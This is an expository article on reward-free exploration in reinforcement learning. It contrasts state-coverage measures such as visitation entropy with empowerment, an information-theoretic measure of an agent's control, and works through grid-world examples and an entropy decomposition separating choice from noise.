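# State coverage and reliable control in reward-free exploration

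## Exploring without reward and measuring what was visited

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment and ordinarily receives a numerical reward for what it does. In reward-free exploration, the agent acts and observes the results, but it receives no reward and has no task yet. Researchers commonly judge such an agent by its state coverage, which is how much of its environment it visits and how evenly. Whether broad coverage shows that an agent can go anywhere depends on what causes the variety in its visits, since an agent can also end up in many places by accident.

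### A world of four cells

An agent moves around a square room with four cells, A and B in the top row, C below A and D below B. Each cell is a *state*, a complete description of the agent's situation for the purposes of the model. The agent's four *actions* are trying to move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every pair of state and action. In the simplest version of the room, these are all 0 or 1, so moving east from A always leads to B. On a slippery floor, moving east from A might lead to B with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.2. States, actions and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

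A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go east", "walk clockwise", or "pick one of the four directions at random each time". A policy may depend on the whole history of the run, though many of the results below concern stationary policies, which use only the current state.

### What exploration without a task is for

One use of exploring without reward is to gather data. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs through many episodes, each with a fresh start, and records the states it met and the actions it took. Then someone supplies a reward function, and a planning program must compute near-optimal behaviour from the record alone. The record must work for any reward function, including one that an adversary picks. They separate the phases because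 engineers often adjust a reward many times before it produces the behaviour they want, and collecting new data for each attempt is wasteful.

Another use is to learn behaviour in advance. *SEMDICE* (2025) aims for a policy that covers the whole state space evenly, so that the agent soon finds a later task's reward even if that reward is very sparse. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) consider the case where nobody can score the old data against the new reward, because feedback comes only when the agent reaches the goal. In that case, it is mainly the policy that carries over to the new task.

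*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) roughly sorts the methods for driving an agent that has no task into three groups. The first gives the agent a bonus, for instance for errors in its own predictions. In the second, the agent sets itself goals, often at the edge of what it has visited. The third optimises coverage directly by making the distribution of visits as uniform as possible.

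### Visits and their entropy

The *state visitation distribution* is the share of time a policy spends in each state, over a stated horizon and set of starting states. An agent that starts in A and walks clockwise visits each cell once in four time points, counting the start, so its distribution is one quarter everywhere. An agent that keeps walking into the north wall of A spends all its time in A.

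Shannon entropy turns such a distribution into one number. Write d(s) for the share of time in state s. The *state entropy*, in bits, is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s),

where the sum runs over all states and an unvisited state contributes zero. It is highest when all states have equal shares, and for four states that maximum is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Five distributions over the four cells show how it behaves.

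| Share of time in A, B, C, D | Fraction of states seen | State entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 of 4 | 2 bits |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 4 of 4 | 1.75 bits |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 3 of 4 | 1.58 bits |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 of 4 | 0.24 bits |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 4 | 0 bits |

Two papers that report "entropy of visits" may be reporting different quantities, because definitions differ in the horizon and in how they combine time steps. Many papers use a discounted distribution, in which the state at time t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1, so early states count more than late ones. If the clockwise walker continues forever and γ is one half, the shares become 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 in the order of the walk. The entropy falls from 2 bits to about 1.64, although the agent behaves as before. Tiapkin and colleagues instead calculate the entropy of the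 distribution over states and actions at each time step and add up the results. On that definition the clockwise walk scores zero, because the agent's state and action are certain at every step.

### Maximising state entropy

The maximum state-entropy objective is to find a policy whose visitation distribution has the highest entropy the environment allows. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known algorithm for it.

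Entropy is not a concave function of the policy, so adjusting the policy's action probabilities little by little to raise the entropy may not reach the global maximum. Hazan and colleagues give a six-state example in which a policy that blends the action probabilities of two others has lower entropy than the average of their entropies. This can happen because the blended policy's state visits are not a blend of the other two policies' visits. They instead use a *mixture*, in which the agent draws one policy from a list at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The visitation distribution of a mixture is exactly the weighted average of its members' distributions, and entropy is concave in the distribution, so small steps in the right direction lead to the global maximum.

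The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current mixture and estimate its visitation distribution.
2. Give every state a reward equal to the slope of the entropy at that distribution. Apart from a constant this is log₂(1/d(s)), so rarely visited states pay most.
3. Have a planner find a policy that is nearly optimal for this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight, and scale the older ones down to make room.

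Suppose the current mixture in the four-cell room has shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The rewards are then 1, 2, 3 and 3. One optimal policy walks from A to the bottom row and then alternates between C and D, so over a long episode it spends about half its time in each. Adding this policy to the mixture with weight 0.2 changes the shares to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and raises the entropy from 1.75 bits to about 1.92. In the next round, A has the lowest reward and the other three cells have equal rewards. A state with no visits would have an infinite reward under this rule, so Hazan and colleagues add a small constant to every share before taking the logarithm.

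They prove that the procedure comes within any chosen error ε of the maximum. When the agent must learn the transition probabilities as it goes, their bound on the number of episodes grows, for small ε, with the cube of the number of states and with 1/ε⁶. For their own step-by-step entropy, Tiapkin and colleagues later reduced the leading term to one proportional to the number of states and to 1/ε².

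The experiments in the 2018 paper are small and described there as preliminary. They used a simulated car in a valley, a pendulum and a four-legged robot called Ant, divided the continuous states into bins, and compared the algorithm with an agent that acts at random. The entropy of the mixture rose from round to round, and Ant reached more distinct positions in the same time as the mixture grew (averaged over 20 runs). The planner in these runs minimised the divergence of the visits from a uniform distribution, rather than maximising entropy itself. This is equivalent to maximising the average of log d(s) over all states. That average falls without limit as any one state's share of visits approaches zero, so maximising it favours neglected states more strongly than maximising entropy does.

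*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) presents a recent successor, EVE, which maximises the undiscounted long-run entropy of state-action pairs. EVE computes the policy from the transition matrix, so it doesn't have to run the policy repeatedly to count visits. Adamczyk and colleagues tested it in deterministic grid worlds with four actions, including a "CliffWorld" in which stepping into the cliff sends the agent back to the start. There EVE nearly reached the largest conceivable entropy, and took fewer iterations than the methods it was compared with, including Hazan's algorithm. They add that in many environments the transitions prevent any policy from reaching that maximum. For example, if cell C in the four-cell room had no exit, an agent that entered C would stay there under any policy. They also warn that the method does not suit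 "noisy TV" problems, in which part of the environment keeps producing unpredictable observations.

### Three things called coverage

The table above distinguishes two of them. The *fraction of states seen* counts a state as soon as the agent has visited it once, while evenness depends on how the agent divides its time among the states. An agent that spends 97% of its time in A has seen the whole room, but its entropy is 0.24 bits. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) places both measures in one family, the Rényi entropies, which have an adjustable parameter α. As α goes to 0, the Rényi entropy becomes the logarithm of the number of states visited, and as α goes to 1, it becomes Shannon entropy.

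Neither measure can replace the other. Pratticò and colleagues point out that a method may discover many states during training and still finish with a policy that stays in a small region, so a count over the training run overstates the final policy's coverage. A policy can also miss a state and still have nearly maximal entropy. With 1,000 states, a policy that visits 999 of them equally and never enters the last one falls short of the maximum entropy by less than 0.002 bits. That last state may be the one that matters to someone who wants to plan for any later reward, so Zhang and colleagues prefer a small α, which penalizes near-zero shares more severely.

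They also show that visiting all states equally often can leave some actions untried. In their example, a chain has five states and two actions, one that moves the agent to the next state and one that sends it back to the first. The policy with the highest state entropy walks the whole chain, returns to the first state, and repeats, so it never tries to turn back from the second state. If a later task rewards only that action in that state, the collected data is useless for that task.

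The remaining sense of coverage accounts for how hard a state is to reach. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant if the highest probability with which *any* policy could reach it at a given step is at least δ. They ignore the other states, because a state that every policy reaches rarely or never has little effect on the value of any plan. In their example, one state is unreachable and another can be reached with a probability of at most one in a million, so both are ignored at δ = 10⁻⁵. The data must contain each significant state in reasonable proportion to its highest probability of being reached. Suppose the floor is so slippery that no policy gets the agent into D in more than 1 episode in 1,000. Data in which 1 episode in 2,000 reaches D are then within a factor of two of the highest possible rate, even though D's tiny share of the visits lowers the entropy.

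To obtain such data, Jin and colleagues set a separate reward for each state and time step, worth 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. They use an existing learning algorithm to find policies that collect each reward, then gather data with policies drawn at random from the whole pool. They prove that the number of episodes any such method needs grows with the square of the number of states. From this, Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that maximising visitation entropy is strictly easier, in that it takes fewer samples. The two goals still overlap. Jin and colleagues also show that a policy close enough to maximising the average log d(s), the score in Hazan's experiments, has a similar guarantee of relative coverage.

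### Being everywhere and being able to go anywhere

All these measures start from a record of where the agent has been. Suppose two agents in the four-cell room start every episode in A, make two moves and stop, and an observer records the cell where each episode ends. The first agent is in the plain version of the room. Before each episode it picks one of the four cells, choosing each equally often, and goes there. Two moves are enough to reach any cell, and the agent uses any spare move to bump into a wall. The second agent is in a version where the floor throws it into a random cell at every move, whatever action it takes.

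After 400 episodes the observer may well have the same tally for both agents, about 100 endings in each cell. Both have seen every state, and both distributions have an entropy of 2 bits. The second agent even does better on coverage in Jin's relative sense, because it reaches D with probability one quarter, the highest any policy could give it, whereas the first agent could have ended in D every time. Yet when asked to be in D after two moves, the first agent always succeeds and the second succeeds one time in four.

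An agent that maximises state entropy has no reason to prefer the first situation to the second. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a three-state example in which every policy with maximal state entropy takes an option that puts the agent in a random state, where it stays, and passes up an action that would have revealed how the environment works. Empowerment, which measures how far an agent's actions determine the next state, distinguishes the two agents.

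Yet a visit to a state sometimes does show that the agent can reach it reliably. In a deterministic grid with a fixed start, like those Adamczyk and colleagues used to test EVE, an agent that has once reached a cell can return by repeating the same moves from the start, even if it first got there by luck. On the floor that throws the agent about, repeating the moves doesn't help. Most environments lie somewhere between these two, and for them it is an open question when a record of many visited states shows that the agent could reach those states on demand.

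## Empowerment as a count of the futures an agent can choose

The two agents in the four-cell room had the same visit counts, but only one could reach a cell on request. They differ in how much the agent's choice determines where it ends up. The definition of empowerment builds on a standard measure of this from information theory.

### How much the action settles the outcome

Write A for what the agent does, which may be one action or a sequence of several, and S′ for the state in which it ends. (The cell called A so far will be "the top-left cell" from here on.) H(S′) is the entropy of the ending states, by the same formula as before but applied to where episodes end rather than to shares of time. *Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows what the agent did:

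H(S′|A) = Σ p(a) H(S′|A = a).

For each possible action a, this takes the entropy of the outcomes that follow it, and then averages these entropies, weighting each by the probability of the action. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two entropies:

I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In the plain room, the agent's two moves determine its final cell, so the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. On the floor that moves the agent at random, knowing both moves doesn't help predict the final cell, so the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

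Mutual information also equals H(A) − H(A|S′), which is how much an observer learns about the action from seeing the outcome. Because it is symmetric, it registers any correlation, whichever way the influence runs. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that always turns left in one room and always right in another. Its action and its current room have high mutual information, but only because the room determines the action. The agent does just one thing in each room, so it can't influence the next state by varying its action. A measure of control therefore has to fix the starting state and let the action vary freely.

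### Channel capacity

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats the agent's situation as a communication channel. A channel, such as a noisy telephone line, turns each input into an output with fixed probabilities p(output|input). The mutual information between input and output depends partly on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's *capacity* is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, so it depends only on the channel.

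In their version, the agent is both sender and receiver. It sends a sequence of n actions and receives whatever its sensor reads after the last of them. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | S₀ = s),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. Klyubin and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any such sequence, whatever it would normally do. If nothing the agent does affects the reading, its empowerment is zero.

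Board games were part of the motivation for empowerment. The discovery of "mobility", the number of moves a player can make in a given position, was a breakthrough in Othello strategy because a player with more moves is on average better off. Unlike a plain count of moves, capacity accounts for cases where several moves have the same result or one move can have several results.

Empowerment measures control over what the agent can perceive. If a patient can make a certain neuron fire but never perceives any effect, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could detect the firing. In the examples below, the agent observes the complete state, so the sensor reading and the state are the same.

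Empowerment still depends on which outcome is measured. Klyubin and colleagues allow the receiver to be the whole series of readings instead of the last one. Two moves from the top-left cell can end in four different cells but trace nine different paths, so empowerment in the same room is 2 bits over the destination and about 3.17 bits over the path. Any figure in bits should therefore state its horizon and outcome variable.

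### Counting states when there is no noise

In a deterministic world, the action sequence fixes the final state, so H(S′|A) is zero and the mutual information is simply H(S′). If the agent can reach N different states at step n, this entropy is at most log₂ N. The agent attains that maximum by picking one sequence for each reachable state and using these sequences equally often. Hence

Eₙ(s) = log₂ N,

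a result that *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) uses as the basis of its calculations.

One move from the top-left cell can end in three cells, since moving north or west hits a wall and leaves the agent in place, so the empowerment is 1.58 bits. Sequences with the same effect count once, so the 16 sequences of two moves, which reach only four cells, give 2 bits. The gap between the number of sequences and the number of destinations widens quickly as sequences get longer. On an unbounded grid where the agent can wait or step to one of four neighbours, the 625 sequences of four actions lead to only 41 cells, which gives about 5.36 bits.

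The formula counts the states the agent can occupy at exactly step n. For example, on an open grid where the agent must move at every step, it can be in a neighbouring cell after one move but not after two. Definitions that allow the agent to stop early, or that use its state at a random later time, give different counts.

When actions have partly random results, 2 raised to the empowerment is still an effective number of outcomes. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, calculated it for a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid carries a passenger between marked locations. Each move had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. For sequences of three actions, the effective number of outcomes ranged from about 4.7 to about 15.6 across the states they plotted. It was generally high in the centre of the grid and low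 in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger, because picking the passenger up is another way to change the state.

### Calculating capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are noisy, someone who wants the capacity has to find the best probabilities for the action sequences. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does this by repeated adjustment, given the transition probabilities:

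1. Give every action sequence the same probability p(a).
2. Work out the overall distribution of outcomes, q(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a).
3. For each sequence, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂[p(s′|a)/q(s′)], where the sum runs over outcomes. This is large when the sequence leads to outcomes that are rare in the overall mix.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale the results so that they add up to one.
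5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average Σ p(a) d(a) hardly changes.

That average is the mutual information under the current probabilities, and it converges to the capacity. The largest d(a) is never below the capacity, so the capacity lies between the two values at every round.

Jung and colleagues illustrate the effect of this adjustment with an agent that has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If the agent uses them equally often, it nearly always reaches state 1, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. In the first round of the algorithm, d is about 0.014 bits for each of the 99 actions and 6.64 bits for the last. Step 4 therefore multiplies the probability of the last action by 100 and leaves the others almost unchanged. After rescaling, the last action has probability one half, and the other 99 share the remaining half. The mutual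 information is now 1 bit, which is the capacity, since the agent can choose between two outcomes.

Long horizons cause the same problem even without duplicated actions. Another example from Jung and colleagues has two actions and three states, the third of which is a trap. From the second state, the agent can always choose between two distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon they calculated. But most long action sequences lead into the trap. With five steps and all 32 sequences equally likely, the mutual information is only about 0.19 bits. An estimate based on random actions would therefore suggest that the agent had almost no control.

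The algorithm is practical only for small problems. An agent with four actions and ten steps has more than a million sequences, and Jung and colleagues note that the computation in each round grows with the square of that number. They extended the method to continuous states, such as the angle of a pendulum, by replacing the sum over outcomes with an average over random samples. In a continuous world without noise, different actions nearly always lead to slightly different states, so every state appears to have the maximum empowerment. They therefore added a little random noise to deterministic simulations, which in effect limits how finely the agent can tell outcomes apart.

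### Eight targets and a chance of missing

Suppose an agent has eight actions, each aimed at a different target state. An action reaches its target with probability 1 − e. Otherwise, the agent lands on one of the other seven targets, each equally likely.

For any action, the uncertainty about the outcome has two parts. One is whether the agent missed, which contributes the binary entropy h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The other is which of the seven other states it landed on, worth log₂ 7 bits, and this arises only in a fraction e of attempts. So

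H(S′|A) = h(e) + e log₂ 7,

whichever action the agent picks. Since this part is fixed, the capacity comes from making H(S′) as large as possible. Choosing the eight actions equally often makes all eight outcomes equally likely and gives the maximum of 3 bits. The empowerment is therefore

log₂ 8 − h(e) − e log₂ 7.

| Chance of a miss, e | Outcome entropy, actions chosen equally often | Entropy left once the action is known | Empowerment | Effective number of outcomes |
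|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 8 |
| 0.1 | 3 bits | 0.75 bits | 2.25 bits | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 3 bits | 1.28 bits | 1.72 bits | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 bits | 2.40 bits | 0.60 bits | 1.5 |
| 7/8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

An observer who records only where the agent lands will find the same even spread in every row. At e = 7/8, the agent hits its target one time in eight, as often as it would land there after any other action, so its choice has no effect. The next section covers how much of the spread in a record comes from choice and how much from noise.

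At e = 0.2, the agent can reach each of eight states with probability 0.8. The effective number of outcomes is 3.3, but this doesn't mean that the agent can reach 3.3 states with certainty. Capacity has its exact practical meaning in communication, where a sender uses the same channel many times and spreads a message over all the uses. With a suitable code, the sender can transmit nearly 1.72 bits per use with a negligible error rate. An agent that has to be in a certain place by a certain time gets only one attempt, so it can't use a code to make failure less likely.

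The formula also gives a positive value when e is above 7/8. At e = 1, the agent always misses its target, but its empowerment is about 0.19 bits because it can choose which of the eight states to rule out. It still can't bring about any one state with probability above one in seven. An agent can therefore have a small positive empowerment without *reliable control* over any state, meaning the ability to bring about a requested state with high probability within a stated number of steps.

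### Potential and effective empowerment

The maximum in the definition makes empowerment independent of what the agent usually does. The agent that keeps walking into the north wall of the four-cell room never leaves its cell, so its state entropy is zero. Its two-step empowerment is still 2 bits, because it could reach any of the four cells by choosing other moves.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction from earlier work between potential and effective empowerment. *Potential empowerment* is the greatest influence on future states available from a given state. *Effective empowerment* is the influence that a particular set of behaviours exerts. For example, a hiker at the summit of a mountain has high potential empowerment because they could take any of the trails down. Effective empowerment measures how much the hiker uses those options, for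 instance by taking different trails on different days.

Formally, they start from a *skill*, which is a policy selected by a label z, so that choosing the label is the agent's choice. The agent draws a label from a uniform distribution and follows that policy from the starting state s. At some random later time, an observer notes the state S₊. (At every step there is a probability of 1 − γ that this is the moment, so a larger γ means a longer horizon.) Then

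effective empowerment = I(Z;S₊ | S₀ = s) for the given skills,

potential empowerment = the maximum of this over all possible sets of skills.

Drawing labels uniformly loses no generality. If the best distribution would use one behaviour twice as often as another, the skill set can give the first behaviour twice as many labels.

If an agent in the eight-target world has learned skills for only four targets and uses them equally often, its effective empowerment is 2 bits and its potential empowerment is 3 bits when it never misses. When it misses with probability e = 0.2, these fall to about 1.23 and 1.72 bits. Learning the other four skills would raise only its effective empowerment.

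Potential empowerment is therefore a property of the state, given the dynamics and the permitted behaviour. It does not depend on the policy the agent follows, because the calculation already considers every alternative. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) notes that the action probabilities that achieve capacity generally differ from those that govern an empowerment-seeking agent's behaviour, because the agent uses the former only to calculate how it *could* affect the world. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) likewise distinguishes the action an agent takes from the "probing" sequences it considers when calculating a state's value but never carries out.

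Strictly speaking, training cannot maximise the empowerment of a state because, as Belikov points out, empowerment is already a maximum. People use "empowerment maximisation" to mean either bringing a policy's actual influence closer to that maximum or teaching the agent to move to states where the maximum is higher. An agent trained only to do the second may find one high-empowerment state and stay there.

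Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so skills that demonstrably lead to different places put a lower limit on the potential empowerment of their starting state. If the skills don't lead to different places, an outside observer can't conclude that potential empowerment is low, because the skills may just be poor.

Papers also disagree about what counts as behaviour. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, find three versions in earlier work: the next action, a sequence of actions, and the label of a policy that responds to events. The choice matters most when the agent acts at random. Suppose an agent in the plain four-cell room starts in the top-left cell and makes two random moves, with all 16 sequences equally likely. The sequence and the final cell share about 1.91 bits of information, because the moves determine the final cell. But if this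 random walk is the agent's only skill, there is only one possible label, so the label and the final cell share 0 bits. Measuring by sequence counts the random draw as part of the agent's behaviour, while measuring by label treats it as policy randomness, which the agent adds after choosing its skill.

### Fixed plans and plans that respond

Klyubin's definition uses *open-loop* behaviour, in which the agent fixes all its actions in advance. Tiomkin and colleagues describe this as running an "action script". In *closed-loop* behaviour, each action can respond to the states met on the way. The two are the same when the horizon is a single action, as in the eight-target example, because the agent meets no intermediate states to respond to.

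It can make a large difference over several steps. For example, suppose an agent in a long corridor of cells can either wait or try to step right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The agent's task is to be exactly five cells to the right of its starting point after ten time steps.

With a fixed plan, the chance of success depends only on how many steps the agent attempts, not on when it waits. If it attempts five steps, all five must succeed, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With six attempts, exactly one must fail, which happens about 39% of the time. With seven, the agent is more likely to overshoot, and the chance of success falls to about 28%. The best fixed plan therefore attempts six steps.

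In the same corridor, with the same two actions and noise, an agent that watches its position can keep stepping until it reaches the fifth cell and then wait. It fails only if fewer than five of ten attempts would succeed, which has a probability of about 0.6%, so it succeeds about 99.4% of the time. For a cell eight steps along, the agent that watches succeeds about 68% of the time and the best fixed plan about 30%.

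The gap also appears in bits, even over a very short horizon. With one time step, the empowerment in this corridor is about 0.62 bits on either definition. With two, the agent can end in any of three cells, so without noise its empowerment would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With noise, the open-loop capacity is about 0.96 bits and the closed-loop capacity is about 1.11. The closed-loop capacity is higher because the agent that watches can reach the middle cell more reliably. The best fixed plan for reaching that cell is to attempt one step, which works 80% of the time. The agent that watches can try again if the first attempt fails, so it succeeds 96% of the time.

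Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment for the same horizon and outcome, because a policy can ignore what it observes. Open-loop empowerment is the right measure for an agent that can't observe anything until it has finished acting, but it may be an underestimate for any other agent.

The underestimate can also reverse the ranking of states. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this in a grid world with an open centre and a narrow corridor in one corner, where an agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions in the centre risks having its position reset. Longer sequences are more likely to trigger a reset. Measured with such sequences, empowerment at the centre falls rapidly as the horizon grows, and the highest values lie inside the corridor, so an agent that sought empowerment by this measure would go there and stay. When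 the agent's actions can depend on its current state, a longer horizon lets it reach more of the grid, and it prefers the centre. (The paper describes this growth as quadratic. On a flat grid that must refer to the number of reachable cells, since empowerment in bits can't exceed the logarithm of that number.) Gregor and colleagues conclude that open-loop policies are unsuitable for measuring empowerment as well as for control. That is too strong for worlds with little noise, and Tiomkin and colleagues say that open-loop empowerment has worked well in a wide variety of cases. They are concerned about environments where a disturbance can push the agent into a situation it can't reverse, or where another agent may react to its actions.

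Once actions respond to states, however, the mutual information between the actions and the final state no longer reliably measures control. Suppose the environment puts the agent in the left or the right room at random and locks the door. The agent sees which room it is in and presses a button marked with that room's name. Its action always matches its final state, so the two share 1 bit of information, although the agent had no influence on where it ended up. The correlation arose because the environment's noise determined the action.

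The remedy is to use the agent's choice of policy as the channel's input, since the agent makes that choice before it observes anything. In the locked room, the agent ends up left or right with equal probability whatever policy it chooses, so the policy and the final room share 0 bits of information. In the corridor, the choice between "stop at the fifth cell" and "stop at the eighth" changes the distribution of final cells, so it counts toward empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues base their closed-loop measure, process empowerment, on a choice among whole policies. They prove that it equals the open-loop measure when the dynamics are deterministic, because the starting state and the actions then fix the entire path and observing it gives the agent no new information to respond to.

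Noise also causes problems for learning algorithms that estimate closed-loop empowerment. One method from the Gregor paper, implicit variational intrinsic control, learns a set of closed-loop behaviours and rewards the agent for making them distinguishable. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that this reward is biased in stochastic environments and that the method can settle on behaviours with less than the maximum empowerment.

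## Where the variety in visited states comes from

Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives

H(S′) = I(A;S′) + H(S′|A).

The total variety of outcomes is the variety explained by the action plus the variety that remains once the action is known. Coverage corresponds to the total and control to the first part, so coverage can be high even when there is little or no control.

### Variety that stays controllable

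Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as maintaining a high variety of observations while keeping them controllable. Kiefer relates this to Ashby's law of requisite variety, the cybernetic principle that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as in the disturbances it has to counter.

Belikov treats the two entropies as separate incentives. An agent trained to increase I(A;S′) from its current state gains from being where many next states are possible, and from taking actions whose results are predictable. In a deterministic world the second incentive disappears, because every result is predictable. Belikov also warns that many possible next states don't add up to wide travel. If S is the current state,

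H(S′) = H(S′|S) + I(S;S′),

and an agent can make H(S′|S) large by staying in a small area where it can switch among many states.

Variety in visited states can also come mostly from differences in where each step begins. Suppose 16 rooms form a ring, and at each step an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or move to the next room. Over a long run it visits all the rooms equally often, so H(S′) is 4 bits. From any given room, it has only two equally likely next rooms, so H(S′|S) is 1 bit. The other 3 bits come from variation in the starting room, which the agent's action at that step can't change.

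Learning programs can confuse these parts. One common way to estimate mutual information is to train a network to tell true outcomes from mismatched ones. If the mismatched outcomes come from anywhere in the data, Belikov shows, the estimate is of

I(S,A;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S),

and the first term has nothing to do with actions. In his example from a strategy game, one frame shows a base with five workers, and a frame from a few seconds later shows nearly the same scene. A network can match the two without looking at the action, since most other frames show different places and armies. To isolate the second term, the mismatched outcomes have to come from the same starting state under other actions. This has a practical cost: Ji and colleagues, in their work on scaling, found that a classifier given the skill's starting state overfitted to it. In continuous tasks they got better results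 by estimating a joint quantity instead, although empowerment is in theory a conditional one.

### Four sources

A record of visits usually pools many time steps, and an agent may choose its actions to reach a goal or at random. Separating the variety due to time, goals and random choice requires adding variables to the split. The derivation below applies the chain rule for entropy directly and is not a result from the literature on empowerment.

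Pick a moment at random from the record and let S now be the state at that moment, so that H(S) is the state entropy. Let T be the time step together with the state in which the episode began, Z the skill or goal that the agent is following, and U all the random draws that the agent makes for itself. An observer who learns T removes I(T;S) bits of uncertainty about the state:

H(S) = I(T;S) + H(S|T).

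What remains splits in the same way when the observer also learns the goal,

H(S|T) = I(Z;S|T) + H(S|T,Z),

and again when the observer learns the agent's random draws,

H(S|T,Z) = I(U;S|T,Z) + H(S|T,Z,U).

Each line is just the definition of mutual information, with everything learned so far held fixed. Substituting the third line into the second, and the second into the first, gives

H(S) = I(T;S) + I(Z;S|T) + I(U;S|T,Z) + H(S|T,Z,U).

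The first term is the variety that comes from the passage of time and from different starts. The second comes from choice, the third from policy randomness, and the fourth from environment noise. None of the terms can be negative, so they are shares of a fixed total.

The order in which the observer learns the variables can change the shares. Time comes first because the observer may need to know the time to see the effect of a choice. Suppose an agent on the ring of 16 rooms has two skills, walking clockwise and walking anticlockwise, and uses them equally often. Over 16 time points, counting the start, either skill visits each room once. A record pooled over time therefore shows no connection between skill and room, and I(Z;S) is zero. But at 14 of the 16 time points the two skills put the agent in different rooms, so I(Z;S|T) is 14/16, or about 0.88 bits. The skill-learning method DIAYN,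 short for "Diversity Is All You Need", rewards the pooled quantity, I(Z;S). According to Belikov, it takes states from anywhere in a run, so it would not reward these two skills for being different.

Choice comes before policy randomness because the agent commits to a goal without knowing how its later random draws will fall. For example, suppose someone requests one of 16 rooms by number, and the agent adds the roll of a 16-sided die to that number, wrapping around after the last room. The request then has no effect on the odds of reaching any room, so all 4 bits belong to policy randomness. In the reverse order, with U before Z, all 4 bits would belong to choice, because someone who saw the die before making the request could get any room they liked. Belikov gives a similar case with two binary actions, where the environment shows 1 at the end if they differ and 0 if they match. If both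 actions are random, an observer who sees only one learns nothing about the result, but the two together determine it, so adding up the effects of single actions would miss this control entirely.

### Four agents in sixteen rooms

Four agents live in separate copies of a building with 16 rooms, and each makes 16 moves per episode. The passenger sits in a cart that visits every room in a fixed order, whatever the passenger does. The tumbler is on a floor that throws it into a random room at every move. The dice-roller has 16 buttons, one for each room, and rolls a die to decide which to press. The request-taker has the same buttons, and before each move someone names a room and the request-taker presses its button. The requests name all rooms equally often, in random order.

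Every agent has a state entropy of 4 bits. The table shows where the bits come from.

| Agent | Time and start | Choice of goal | Policy randomness | Environment noise | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tumbler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 bits | 0 |
| Dice-roller | 0 | 0 | 4 bits | 0 | 4 bits |
| Request-taker | 0 | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 4 bits |

You can't tell these agents apart from a list of visited rooms without times. Adding the times is enough to identify the passenger, because its room can be predicted from the time. With a log of actions, you can also identify the tumbler, because its next room doesn't depend on what it did. You can distinguish the dice-roller from the request-taker only with a list of the requests, because both press buttons in random order and arrive where the buttons lead.

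*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for recorded data. Earlier estimators check whether a policy's outcomes match its intentions, but a log of someone else's behaviour doesn't include the intentions. The paper's method learns a new set of skills from the recorded transitions, without trying to recover the original intentions, and calculates how distinguishable the futures of those skills would be. This can work because potential empowerment doesn't depend on the policy that produced the log.

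The last column of the table can't be calculated from the others. Suppose an agent with the 16 buttons presses them in numerical order. Its 4 bits all come from time, like the passenger's, but its empowerment is still 4 bits. The request-taker's bits also all come from time if the requests always arrive in the same order, because the request at any given time never varies and I(Z;S|T) is therefore zero. To measure the effect of choice, an experimenter has to vary the requests independently of time.

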